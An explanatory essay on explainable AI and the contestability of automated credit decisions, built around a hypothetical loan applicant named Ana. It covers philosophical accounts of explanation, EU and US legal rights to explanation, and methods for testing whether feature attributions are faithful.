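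Van Fraassen also thinks that context can reverse the direction of an explanation. In his story, a man built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would reach a particular terrace at sunset. The length of the shadow then seems to explain the height of the tower, although normally the height explains the shadow. Critics answer that the man's *wish* for a shadow of that length, not the shadow itself, explains the height. This seems right. If a dishonest broker typed 37 as Ana's income because that gives exactly 15 points, the broker's aim would explain the figure on the form, but the score wouldn't, because the computer calculated it afterwards.

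### How much may depend on the person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a harmless way for explanation to depend on people's interests from a threatening one. The harmless way is that people want different things explained. A traditional theorist such as Hempel could treat "why me rather than Ben?" and "why me rather than Carla?" as two things to explain, each with its own correct answer. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* similarly argues that questions with and without a stated contrast can have equivalent readings. The dependence is threatening if Ana's interests still determine whether something counts as an explanation after her question is completely clear.

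Räz worries that if the person who asks can decide freely whether an answer is adequate, adequacy could depend on their mood. He thinks an explanation needs both facts and an audience that can grasp it, and that each requirement limits how fully one can meet the other. But a clear question greatly restricts the answer. If Ana asks which small changes would have reversed the decision, only facts about where the model's decisions change can answer her. Her purpose restricts the answer too. A debt of 5 would have got her the loan and a debt of 8 wouldn't, however satisfied she was with the adviser who told her 8.

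Räz also denies that every request for an explanation is contrastive. Ana might ask only which figures the lender used, and could learn from the reply that a clerk had mistyped her income. A contrast can also be between models, not just between applicants or sets of inputs. Ana could ask why the lender uses this model rather than one that might have approved her. A lender that interprets every question as "what would I have to change?" treats the model as fixed, even though the model may be what needs explaining.

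### Experiments with interactive explanations

If people differ in what they want to know, those who can ask or try things out should learn more than those who get a fixed explanation. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, with 199 participants and a university admissions algorithm. Some participants could change an applicant's details and see the effect on the decision, while others got a static explanation. Interactive explanations improved people's understanding, both on test questions and in their own ratings, but took more time. Neither the type of explanation nor how well people understood the algorithm affected their trust in its decisions. The result matters for Ana because these participants, like her, weren't experts, and the interactive version let them choose their own contrasts.

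Conversation appears to help too. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) gave people static explanations of three models and then let them talk to a human expert. Afterwards, participants were better at picking the most accurate model and reported more understanding and trust. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2023) automated the conversation with TalkToModel, a program that turns a typed question into operations on the model and reports the results. With a model that predicts disease, 73% of healthcare workers said they would use TalkToModel over an existing system, and 85% of machine-learning professionals found it easier to use. These percentages measure preference, which is weaker evidence than a test of understanding.

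People who understand a system better don't necessarily use it better. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) found that interactive explanations made people rate an AI's help as more useful but did little to improve their decisions, and might reinforce their biases. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), people decided on loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some could explore explanations on a dashboard and others through a chat interface. The chat led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but both groups clearly over-relied on the system, following it when it was wrong. A version of the chat that ran on a large language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that an illusion of understanding contributed to the over-reliance.

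The participants in that study acted as loan officers, so the finding applies to Ana only indirectly. She has no advice to follow or overrule, but she could still trust a wrong answer. If a chatbot told her that a debt of 8 was low enough, she could ask it ten more questions and still have the wrong figure. Her questions would help much more if the chatbot reran the lender's model before answering each one.

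## The view that the person affected is owed reasons they can contest

Suppose the lender truthfully answers every question Ana has about its model. She learns that her postcode lowered her score by ten points and that she would have got the loan without the flag. She could accept this and still object that the lender shouldn't hold her neighbours' missed payments against her, or that it has recorded her income wrongly. On another view, the lender owes Ana something she can use to judge its decision and challenge it, and an account of the mechanism matters only as far as it helps her do that.

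### Why someone acted and whether it was right

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which really count in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

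Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are meant to reveal something like a model's motivating reasons but can't, because they only approximate the model after the fact. Babic and colleagues think people should ask for normative reasons instead. They compare this to an American appeals judge reviewing the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without trying to find out what moved that judge. Even if the trial judge is a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, the appeal depends on whether the stated reasons are sound.

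On this account, people can justify using a model that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it relieves pain, and patients trust it because of the trials and institutions behind it. Understanding a model can also make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open algorithm for allocating donated organs that uses sensible criteria, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

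For Ana, a justification might start with evidence that people in flagged postcodes repay less often than other people with the same income and debt. The lender would then have to argue that it is fair to count this against someone who may never have missed a payment herself. Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to do this moral reasoning. They don't expect a justification for every output. A firm that trades shares by algorithm needn't justify each trade, but a patient who doesn't get a scarce treatment may have a right to a justification. In less serious cases, people might have to apply for one.

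An institution that has to justify a decision puts its reasons on record for others to criticise. It also gets a chance to reconsider, and it shows some respect for the person who lost out. Babic and colleagues admit that a justification can also be used to keep people quiet.

The sports-car example raises a difficulty for their view, because nobody can object to that rule without finding out about it. Babic and colleagues also mention the principle that a patient's race should never affect their place in the queue, and checking this requires some knowledge of what the model uses. The comparison with appeals has a similar limit because, as they note, evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter however good the written opinion was. If Ana's lender defended its refusal by pointing to her debt, the reason might sound respectable, and she would never learn to ask about her postcode.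 She seems to need a true account of at least part of what the model did, as well as an argument that it was right.

### Explanations that purport to justify

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, still favors explaining the model but asks less of the explanation. He is interested in explanations that "purport to justify" a decision. Such an explanation gives someone who knows the relevant standards enough information to judge whether the decision was justified, and may show that it wasn't. In one of his examples, LIME showed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Snow isn't a feature of wolves, so anyone who learns that the classifier relied on it can reject it as a reason for the classification.

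Zerilli thinks an explanation can often do this job if it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. His model is the way people ordinarily explain actions by beliefs and aims. For example, a council that bans tall buildings might say that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary. People don't expect it to explain what happened in the councillors' brains as well. Zerilli would accept the same kind of explanation from a machine that does an official's job, unless there is some special reason to treat machines differently. He claims only that describing machines as having beliefs can make them easier to predict, not that they literally have them.

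He accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation, for instance if the short one doesn't predict well or nobody can tell whether the reason is good. One system rated pneumonia patients with asthma as more likely to recover. This makes sense only to someone who knows that hospitals treat these patients more aggressively.

Prediction isn't a strict enough test for Ana, though. The false explanation that she lost ten points for renting would predict every score correctly if the renters were exactly the people in flagged postcodes. If Ana complained that renting doesn't make her a bad risk, the lender could truthfully reply that it ignores housing status. Zerilli discusses a case like Rudin's, in which an explanation cites race although the model doesn't use it. He calls the explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable, because it picks up a real correlation. Such an explanation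 could help someone investigating the whole system, but Ana can't challenge her refusal without knowing which fact the lender used.

### A right to explanation and its critics

In 2022 the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation based on people's interest in informed self-advocacy. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that she regards the ability to contest decisions as central to this interest. Self-advocacy also includes navigating society's rules to reach one's goals.

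Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs. The employers used an algorithm that took personality tests into account, and it rejected him. A lawsuit claimed that the test results were irrelevant to the work and caused people with certain mental health conditions to be rejected. Behm could hardly have made that case without knowing that the test had counted against him.

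Huang and Grote report that Taylor, like Karlan and Kugelberg, objects that a right to explanation would create a double standard, demanding far more openness about algorithms than people expect from service industries, public policy or even science. A bank manager might turn Ana down with a vague remark about affordability, and it isn't obvious why a bank that uses a model should owe her much more. Grote, in earlier work with Paulo, doubted that most people have the statistical and specialist knowledge to use explanations of algorithms. They preferred to have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, as such institutions do for medicines.

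Comparing machine decisions with human ones doesn't establish how much explanation anyone deserves. One could remove the double standard by requiring less explanation from machines, as Zerilli in effect does, or more from bank managers. American credit law already requires specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a scoring system made the decision.

Huang and Grote reply that the critics' alternatives leave out the individual's agency. If an independent body certified the lender's model, Ana would have some assurance about the model in general, but she wouldn't find out that a clerk had mistyped her income.

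### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that people often run together when they ask for an explanation.

| Purpose | What it concerns | What might serve it in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Whether to use the model at all | Evidence that it predicts repayment reliably and treats groups fairly |
| Recourse | Changing a future decision | "With a debt of 5 you would be approved" |
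| Contestability | Changing a past decision | "With an unflagged postcode you would have been approved" |

The lender and its developers have to show that the model is reliable, which takes expertise that Ana doesn't have. But if she contests her own refusal, she has to find what went wrong. Advice on recourse assumes that the original decision was acceptable and that the lender and Ana are cooperating. Someone who contests a decision suspects a mistake, and the lender may prefer that she doesn't find it.

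Huang and Grote define contestability as having information that can serve as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, where "revoked" includes a review, a correction or a new run of the procedure. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision.

Recourse and contestability usually need different counterfactuals. Recourse depends on facts a person can change, but some of the best grounds for contesting a decision are facts she can't change, such as her race or age. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is useless as advice but could be a good reason to demand a review. A program that searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might never produce this statement. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual about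 a factor the decision-maker shouldn't have used, even if it doesn't describe the smallest change.

Checking whether a decision depended on suspect characteristics, such as race or sex, takes many counterfactuals because the characteristics can act in combination. An employer's model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Two suspect characteristics require testing three changes, three require seven, and ten require 1,023.

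A decision can also be wrong for one person even when the model is generally accurate and uses only acceptable factors. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whose hospital predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is generally sensible. But it doesn't fit Yaojun, because he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him grounds to object only if he knows enough about diet, iron and his condition to recognize this.

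Counterfactuals are a slow way to find a mistake in the data. An applicant might notice that she already meets the target in her letter and realise that the lender has the wrong figure, but only if the letter includes that figure. It is much easier for the lender to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote don't think the lender can choose one counterfactual that would suit everyone who wants to contest a decision. They propose letting the people affected choose and test a limited number themselves. If Ana had three tests, she could run her application with an unflagged postcode and learn that she would have passed. She could then try a different age, if the lender had asked for her age, and use the last test to see whether correcting her income would change the result.

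The lender has a reason to limit the tests, because someone who runs enough of them may reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Ana's rule is so simple that a few well-chosen tests would reveal most of it if the lender showed her the scores. But a strict limit makes her more likely to run out of tests before she finds the problem.

The person affected also has to know what to test. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows more about her own life than the doctor does but may not realise which details matter. They therefore take up Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. A case worker who heard about Behm's diagnosis and his good reports from earlier jobs could have suggested testing the personality score.

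Case workers would cost much more than automatic letters, and Huang and Grote leave open how much spending is reasonable. They also worry that people who are already well off would be best at learning what a model rewards and adjusting their applications to match. Their proposal is convincing mainly as a warning that counterfactuals are not a cheap way to make decisions contestable.

### When a decision is wrong by the lender's own standards

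The lender may stand by its decision after a review. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should make a decision-maker change its decision, given the standards it already accepts.

Their definitions separate what the lender wants to know from what it can know. It wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't see the future, so it accepts some risk and sets a threshold τ. Let p(x) be the real probability that someone with characteristics x will repay. The lender has only a model's estimate of this probability, written p̂, and a record of the person's characteristics, x̃, which may contain mistakes. There are then three decisions to compare:

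- The normatively correct decision approves exactly the people who would repay.
- The epistemically correct decision approves a person if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision approves a person if p̂(x̃) > τ.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. "Epistemic" means concerning knowledge. "Normative" is used more narrowly here than by Babic and colleagues, and refers only to the principle the lender has committed itself to, whether or not that principle is fair.

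Suppose the lender requires a repayment probability above 90%, and 93 out of 100 people with Ana's characteristics repay. The epistemically correct decision is to approve her. If the model puts her probability at 80% and the lender refuses her, she can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds, even if she is one of the seven who wouldn't have repaid. In that case the refusal is normatively correct, but only by luck.

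### Why an odd explanation shows only an error nearby

People often spot a problem when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues built a decision tree from 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. It seems absurd that someone could get a loan by asking for 38 more.

If the two applications deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right.

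This tree was also a poor model. Freiesleben and colleagues included it as an example of a model that fits its training data too closely. It was right 68% of the time, but approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time, because 70% of the people in the data were good risks. A lender's real model would probably produce fewer oddities like this.

They also construct an artificial example in which the correct answers are known. The threshold is 50%. When an applicant's real probability of repaying is below 50%, the model's estimate is double that probability. Above 50%, the estimate falls as the real probability rises. The table shows this model applied to a few applicants.

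| Real probability of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Epistemically correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 49% | 98% | Approve | Refuse |
| 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

The applicant with a 20% probability could point out that someone very similar, with 26%, gets a loan. The two should get the same decision, as common sense suggests, but both should be refused. The counterfactual therefore shows that approving the other person was a mistake.

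LIME has a similar problem. Near the applicant with 60%, it would correctly report that the model's estimate falls as the real probability rises. The estimate should rise too, so the model's estimates must be inaccurate, but the model still makes the correct decision for this applicant and everyone close by.

Anchors, another kind of local explanation, are conditions under which the model makes the same decision in almost all similar cases. For the applicant with 55%, an anchor could be "approve anyone between 26% and 75%". Someone who knows that people below 50% should be refused will see that this is wrong, but the mistake affects the person with 49%, not the one with 55%.

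Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such conflicts imply an error somewhere near the person. They call a decision "somewhere contestable" if someone nearby gets an epistemically incorrect decision. That is weak evidence about the person's own decision, because most models make mistakes somewhere. The inference also relies on common sense being right, and sometimes it isn't. Two applicants aged 17 and 18 may be almost identical, but a lender can have a good legal reason to approve only the older one.

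Still, the conflict may be enough to justify the review that Huang and Grote have in mind. If a bank learned that it would have approved a customer if she had asked for 38 more, someone there could reasonably look at her application again.

### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong data, relevant facts that the model did not use, and conflicting predictions from equally good models.

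Ana's case is clearest when the data is wrong. If her real income is 38 and the clerk typed 30, the lender's rule gives her 16 points and a loan. The lender could dispute this only by doubting its own model. For this argument, Ana needs to see her record and run the corrected version through the model, but she doesn't need to know how the model works.

She might also know relevant facts that the model doesn't use. Suppose she has paid rent larger than the loan repayments, always on time, for eight years. The refusal could be correct given her income, debt and postcode, but incorrect once someone considers the rent too. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. They prove that if predictions make the best possible use of the information, adding more information never increases the expected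 number of normatively incorrect decisions. In practice, the lender has no model that includes rent, so Ana has to argue that eight years of payments should outweigh a seven-point shortfall, and how well this works will depend on who hears her.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from how developers build models. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, including the random numbers a program starts from. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set.

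Suppose the lender builds ten models in this way and they differ only in the deduction for a flagged postcode. Ana has 30 − 12 = 18 points before the deduction and needs 15, so a model approves her if it deducts three points or fewer. Three models deduct between zero and three points and approve her, while the other seven deduct between six and twelve and refuse her.

If she should get the loan, seven of the ten models are wrong about her. If she shouldn't, three are wrong. The lender had no good reason to prefer one model to another, so the probability that it picked one that is wrong about Ana is at least

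min(3/10, 7/10) = 30%

This assumes that her data are correct, and ten models give only a rough estimate.

The figure is a strong reason to look at Ana's case again, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. It would also be 30% if seven models approved her and three refused, although her complaint would then seem much stronger. If all ten refused her, the figure would be zero, but they could all be making the same mistake. So disagreement between models seems a better reason to have a person review the decision than to reverse it automatically.

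None of this evidence would help Ana if her real objection is to the use of postcodes. Her record may be correct, she may have no further facts to add, and all ten models may rate people with her characteristics and postcode as too likely to default. Refusing her would then be correct by the lender's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

But a counterfactual can be very useful for this complaint. "With an unflagged postcode you would have been approved" shows that Ana's postcode made the difference, though not that the lender misjudged her chances of repaying. If the lender isn't allowed to use postcodes, she needs little more than that. The argument that ordinary explanations can't justify a reversal therefore applies to complaints about accuracy, but much less to complaints about the factors a lender uses.

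### What American lenders must disclose

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just tell Ana that she missed the pass mark or didn't meet its internal policy. The official commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

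The rule mainly requires the stated reasons to be true. A lender that told Ana it refused her because she rents, when its model doesn't use housing status, would break the rule even if that explanation predicted all the model's decisions. The notice might alert Ana to a mistake or possible discrimination, but the duty to send it doesn't require the lender to reconsider.

### What European data protection law requires

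Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

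These articles don't mention a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the right existed. The main ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain facts about her equally. But the information it sent suggested her credit was very good. An expert for the Austrian court thought she should get the formula, the values for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the agency's account.

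The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The main purpose of the right is to let people use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the decision.

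This combines several standards. An account of principles that the lender didn't apply would fail because it is false, and the lender's printout of unexplained letters would probably fail because Ana can't follow it. The ruling also treats the explanation as a way to contest the decision. According to the CJEU's press release, it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have affected the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an organisation that claims the information is a trade secret may have to disclose it privately to a court or authority.

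Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR's right to express a point of view as including a right to submit facts that the model ignored. They also argue that a right to explanation could include testing the model with other inputs and learning how much equally good models disagree. These interpretations are reasonable if the purpose is to contest decisions, but the ruling doesn't go that far. Article 22 doesn't specify what evidence would oblige a lender to reverse a decision.

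### The explanation right in the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the people affected believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a person makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

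The explanation Article 86 requires is partly about the lender's process. Ana could ask whether an employee simply followed the score and what the main grounds for the refusal were. But Article 86 doesn't itself give her a right to contest the answer.

It is less clear whether she could use the right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions that don't include Article 86. On a literal reading, the right is already in force. But the rules for classifying high-risk systems are among the exceptions, and they don't apply to systems like the lender's until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected by the delay. A lender could argue that until December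 2027 it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover.

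## Can the accuracy of an explanation be checked?

All of these views need an explanation to be right about something in the model, even if only about what made the difference. The lender can check a counterfactual by running the application again with the changes it describes. A feature attribution is much harder to check, because no single run can confirm that her postcode was worth −10, and if the model combines hundreds of decision trees, nobody has a correct attribution to compare with the one in her letter. As *XAI-Units* (2025) points out, most measures then give only a rough idea of how an explanation method compares with others, not of how good it is.

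Researchers test explanations indirectly. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) describes tests that disturb the inputs or the model, compare explanations with one another, or start from a known answer.

### Removing the features called important

If the postcode really mattered most to Ana's score, changing it should move the score more than changing anything else. In a removal test, the tester deletes the features that an explanation picks out, or replaces them with neutral values, and records how far the output moves. The tester can also keep those features and remove everything else.

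Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define both versions. Let s(x) be how strongly the model supports its output for a case x, and let R be the features that the explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the features it names changes the model's output a lot, and a low sufficiency score, because those features alone nearly reproduce the output. But the two tests can favour different explanations. Suppose another lender takes ten points off anyone who lives in a flagged postcode, has moved house in the past year, or both, and another six off anyone in a new job. Ana fits all three descriptions, so she loses 16 points. One explanation names her postcode and another names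 her job.

| Explanation | Points lost without that feature | Points lost with that feature alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 16 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| New job | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The job does better on comprehensiveness, and the postcode does better on sufficiency. Both tests worked correctly. A different postcode wouldn't have helped Ana, since she would still have lost ten points for moving, but a flagged postcode by itself lowers an applicant's score more than a new job does.

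Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common tests. The third test, infidelity, changes the inputs at random, uses the attribution to predict how the output will change, and averages the squared errors. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these choices. They examine a procedure that an American bank proposed for selecting the reasons in credit-refusal notices, and conclude that the setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but not others.

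Removal has practical problems too. An application with no income figure, or with an income of zero, may be unlike anything the model was trained on, and the output may change just because the input is strange. The tester can instead remove the feature from the training data and retrain the model, but this produces a different model, which may have learned to get the same information from other features. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that both kinds of test rank explanation methods inconsistently. A method can do well when the tester removes the most important features first but badly when the tester starts with the least important.

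Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, use a gentler test. They add a little random noise to the features that the explanation treats as unimportant and measure how much the prediction changes. Small changes keep the inputs realistic, but they can fail to cross a threshold that affects the prediction. For example, varying Ana's debt between 11 and 13 would not reveal the lender's penalty for debts over 20.

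A test can also resemble the explanation method it is testing. LIME alters the inputs and records the outputs, which is roughly what a removal test does. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some tests mainly measure how similar a method is to the test.

### Planting a known cause

Some tests avoid these problems by using a model whose workings are known. Dai and colleagues use models with readable weights, such as logistic regression. They score an explanation by the share of its top features that are also among the model's top features. If the model's three largest weights belong to income, debt and postcode, an explanation that lists income, postcode and age scores two out of three.

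Researchers can also test an explanation on invented data. They write a rule that produces the outcomes, train a model on the results, and check whether the explanation identifies the features the rule uses. However, the model may not have learned the rule. If it relies on age, which is not in the rule, an explanation that reports this reliance is accurate but will score lower.

Checking an explanation against known weights is more direct, but a model with readable weights hardly needs a post hoc explanation, and a method that explains such a model accurately may still fail on a neural network. Tests with planted causes are therefore more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming that a method is good.

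### Scrambling the model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised what a model had learned and looked at whether the explanations changed. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods failed this check, producing the same attributions for randomised models as for trained ones.

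If someone replaced all the numbers in the lender's rule with random ones and Ana's letter still gave −10 for her postcode, the letter would not be describing the rule. If the figure did change, the letter would pass this minimum test, but −10 could still have been wrong, because a wrong explanation can also change when the rule does.

### Whether the tests agree

The weaknesses of individual tests would matter less if different tests ranked explanation methods in the same order. *DocXEval* (2026) compared the rankings from several faithfulness tests on models that process documents. Five tests agreed strongly with one another. A sixth agreed with them moderately, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Infidelity and a test called monotonicity agreed with none of the others.

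How closely different tests of explanations agree also depends on whether results are pooled. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a test that builds a predictor from the explanations and measures how well it matches the black box on new cases. The correlation between its rankings and those from infidelity was only 0.12 when the researchers pooled all their datasets and models, but 0.43 within a single dataset and model, which is the situation someone choosing a method would face.

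*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises researchers to use several tests and report where the results disagree. This is sensible, but it doesn't help them decide which result to believe.

Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, include preliminary results from a review by Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications. Many of the terms overlap or are synonyms, so there are probably far fewer than 250 distinct ideas. There is also no agreed threshold for an acceptable explanation. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, looked for one in earlier surveys and found none for any criterion.

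### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods also give conflicting explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

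The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a correlation of 0.90), but two other methods had a correlation of only 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels.

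Some of these disagreements are probably not errors. A gradient method reports the slope, which is how fast the output changes as an input increases. For Ana's income the slope is +1, because each extra thousand adds a point. SHAP gives her income −5, because she earns five thousand less than the approved applicant in the comparison. Both numbers are correct despite their opposite signs, because they measure different things, but someone who saw them side by side could easily conclude that one is wrong.

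Practitioners seldom had a good way to choose between explanations that disagreed. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Getting different explanation methods to agree wouldn't by itself show that their explanations are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way of training models so that different methods give more similar explanations. If a developer trained a model this way, agreement would partly reflect that training, so it would be weaker evidence of accuracy.

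### Explanations that start from the output

Suppose the lender's staff put refused applications in red folders, and the folder colour later gets into the data. Colour would predict refusals almost perfectly. But the explanation "the lender refused Ana because her folder is red" would reverse cause and effect, since her application went into a red folder only after the lender refused it.

Tan and colleagues call this kind of mistake explanatory inversion. An inverted explanation leans on the model's output instead of reporting how the inputs led to it. Their inversion score combines two quantities:

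inversion score = √((R² + (1 − F)²) ÷ 2)

R stands for reliance on the output. To measure it, the tester changes one feature at a time and checks how closely changes in that feature's attribution follow changes in the output. F stands for faithfulness, which is higher when the features with large attributions are the ones that change the output when altered. A score of 0 means no inversion and 1 means complete inversion.

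To test this, Tan and colleagues trained models on invented data with six features, only two of which affected the outcome. After training, they replaced one of the irrelevant features with a noisy copy of the outcome, much like the folder colour. For SHAP explanations of a neural network, the inversion score rose from 25.7% to 42.3%. Scores rose for every method and model they tried, though for LIME on text only from 58.0% to 58.5%. Their proposed correction, which shrinks unstable attributions, reduced the increase by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

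This is good evidence that a planted feature can distort explanations, but weaker evidence that inversion is the reason. In the neural network example, R rose only from 8.7% to 12.6%, while F fell from 64.8% to 41.5%. If R hadn't changed, the score would still have reached about 41.8%. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from lower faithfulness, which older tests also measure. The explanations also stayed fairly close to the true importance of the features, with similarity falling from 88% to 83%.

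R may not measure a fault, either. If Ana's debt passed 20, her score would fall sharply, so a good attribution for debt should change too. The paper states at one point that a higher R means less inversion, but by its formula a higher R means more. The test also assumes that the model doesn't use the planted feature. A model trained on random noise may have come to depend on it slightly, in which case an attribution that gives it some weight would be correct.

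### Why an attribution may not answer a simple question

Better tests wouldn't help if an accurate attribution still couldn't tell people what they want to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen with any method that has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the comparison cases.
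- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path from a comparison case to the actual one. People often cite these properties as reasons to trust such methods.

The problem is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose two models give Ana points for her income, and she is compared with an applicant whose income is 35.

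| Income | Points in model A | Points in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | 31 |
| 30 (Ana) | 30 | 30 |
| 31 | 31 | 29 |
| 35 (comparison) | 35 | 35 |

In both models, income gets an attribution of 30 − 35 = −5. But a raise of one thousand would gain Ana a point in model A and lose her one in model B. The attribution depends only on the two end points, so she can't tell from it whether a small raise would help.

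Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. For any attribution and any behaviour close to Ana, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Now suppose someone uses the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about that behaviour. Let p be the lowest chance of a correct answer among the models for which the answer is yes, and q the lowest among those for which it is no. Then

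p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves this, with 0.5 for each. The result holds for every way of reading the attribution. It applies to questions about which way to change a feature and whether the model is sensitive to it at all. It requires a class of models that is flexible enough away from the case being explained, and ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

This is a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. In a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

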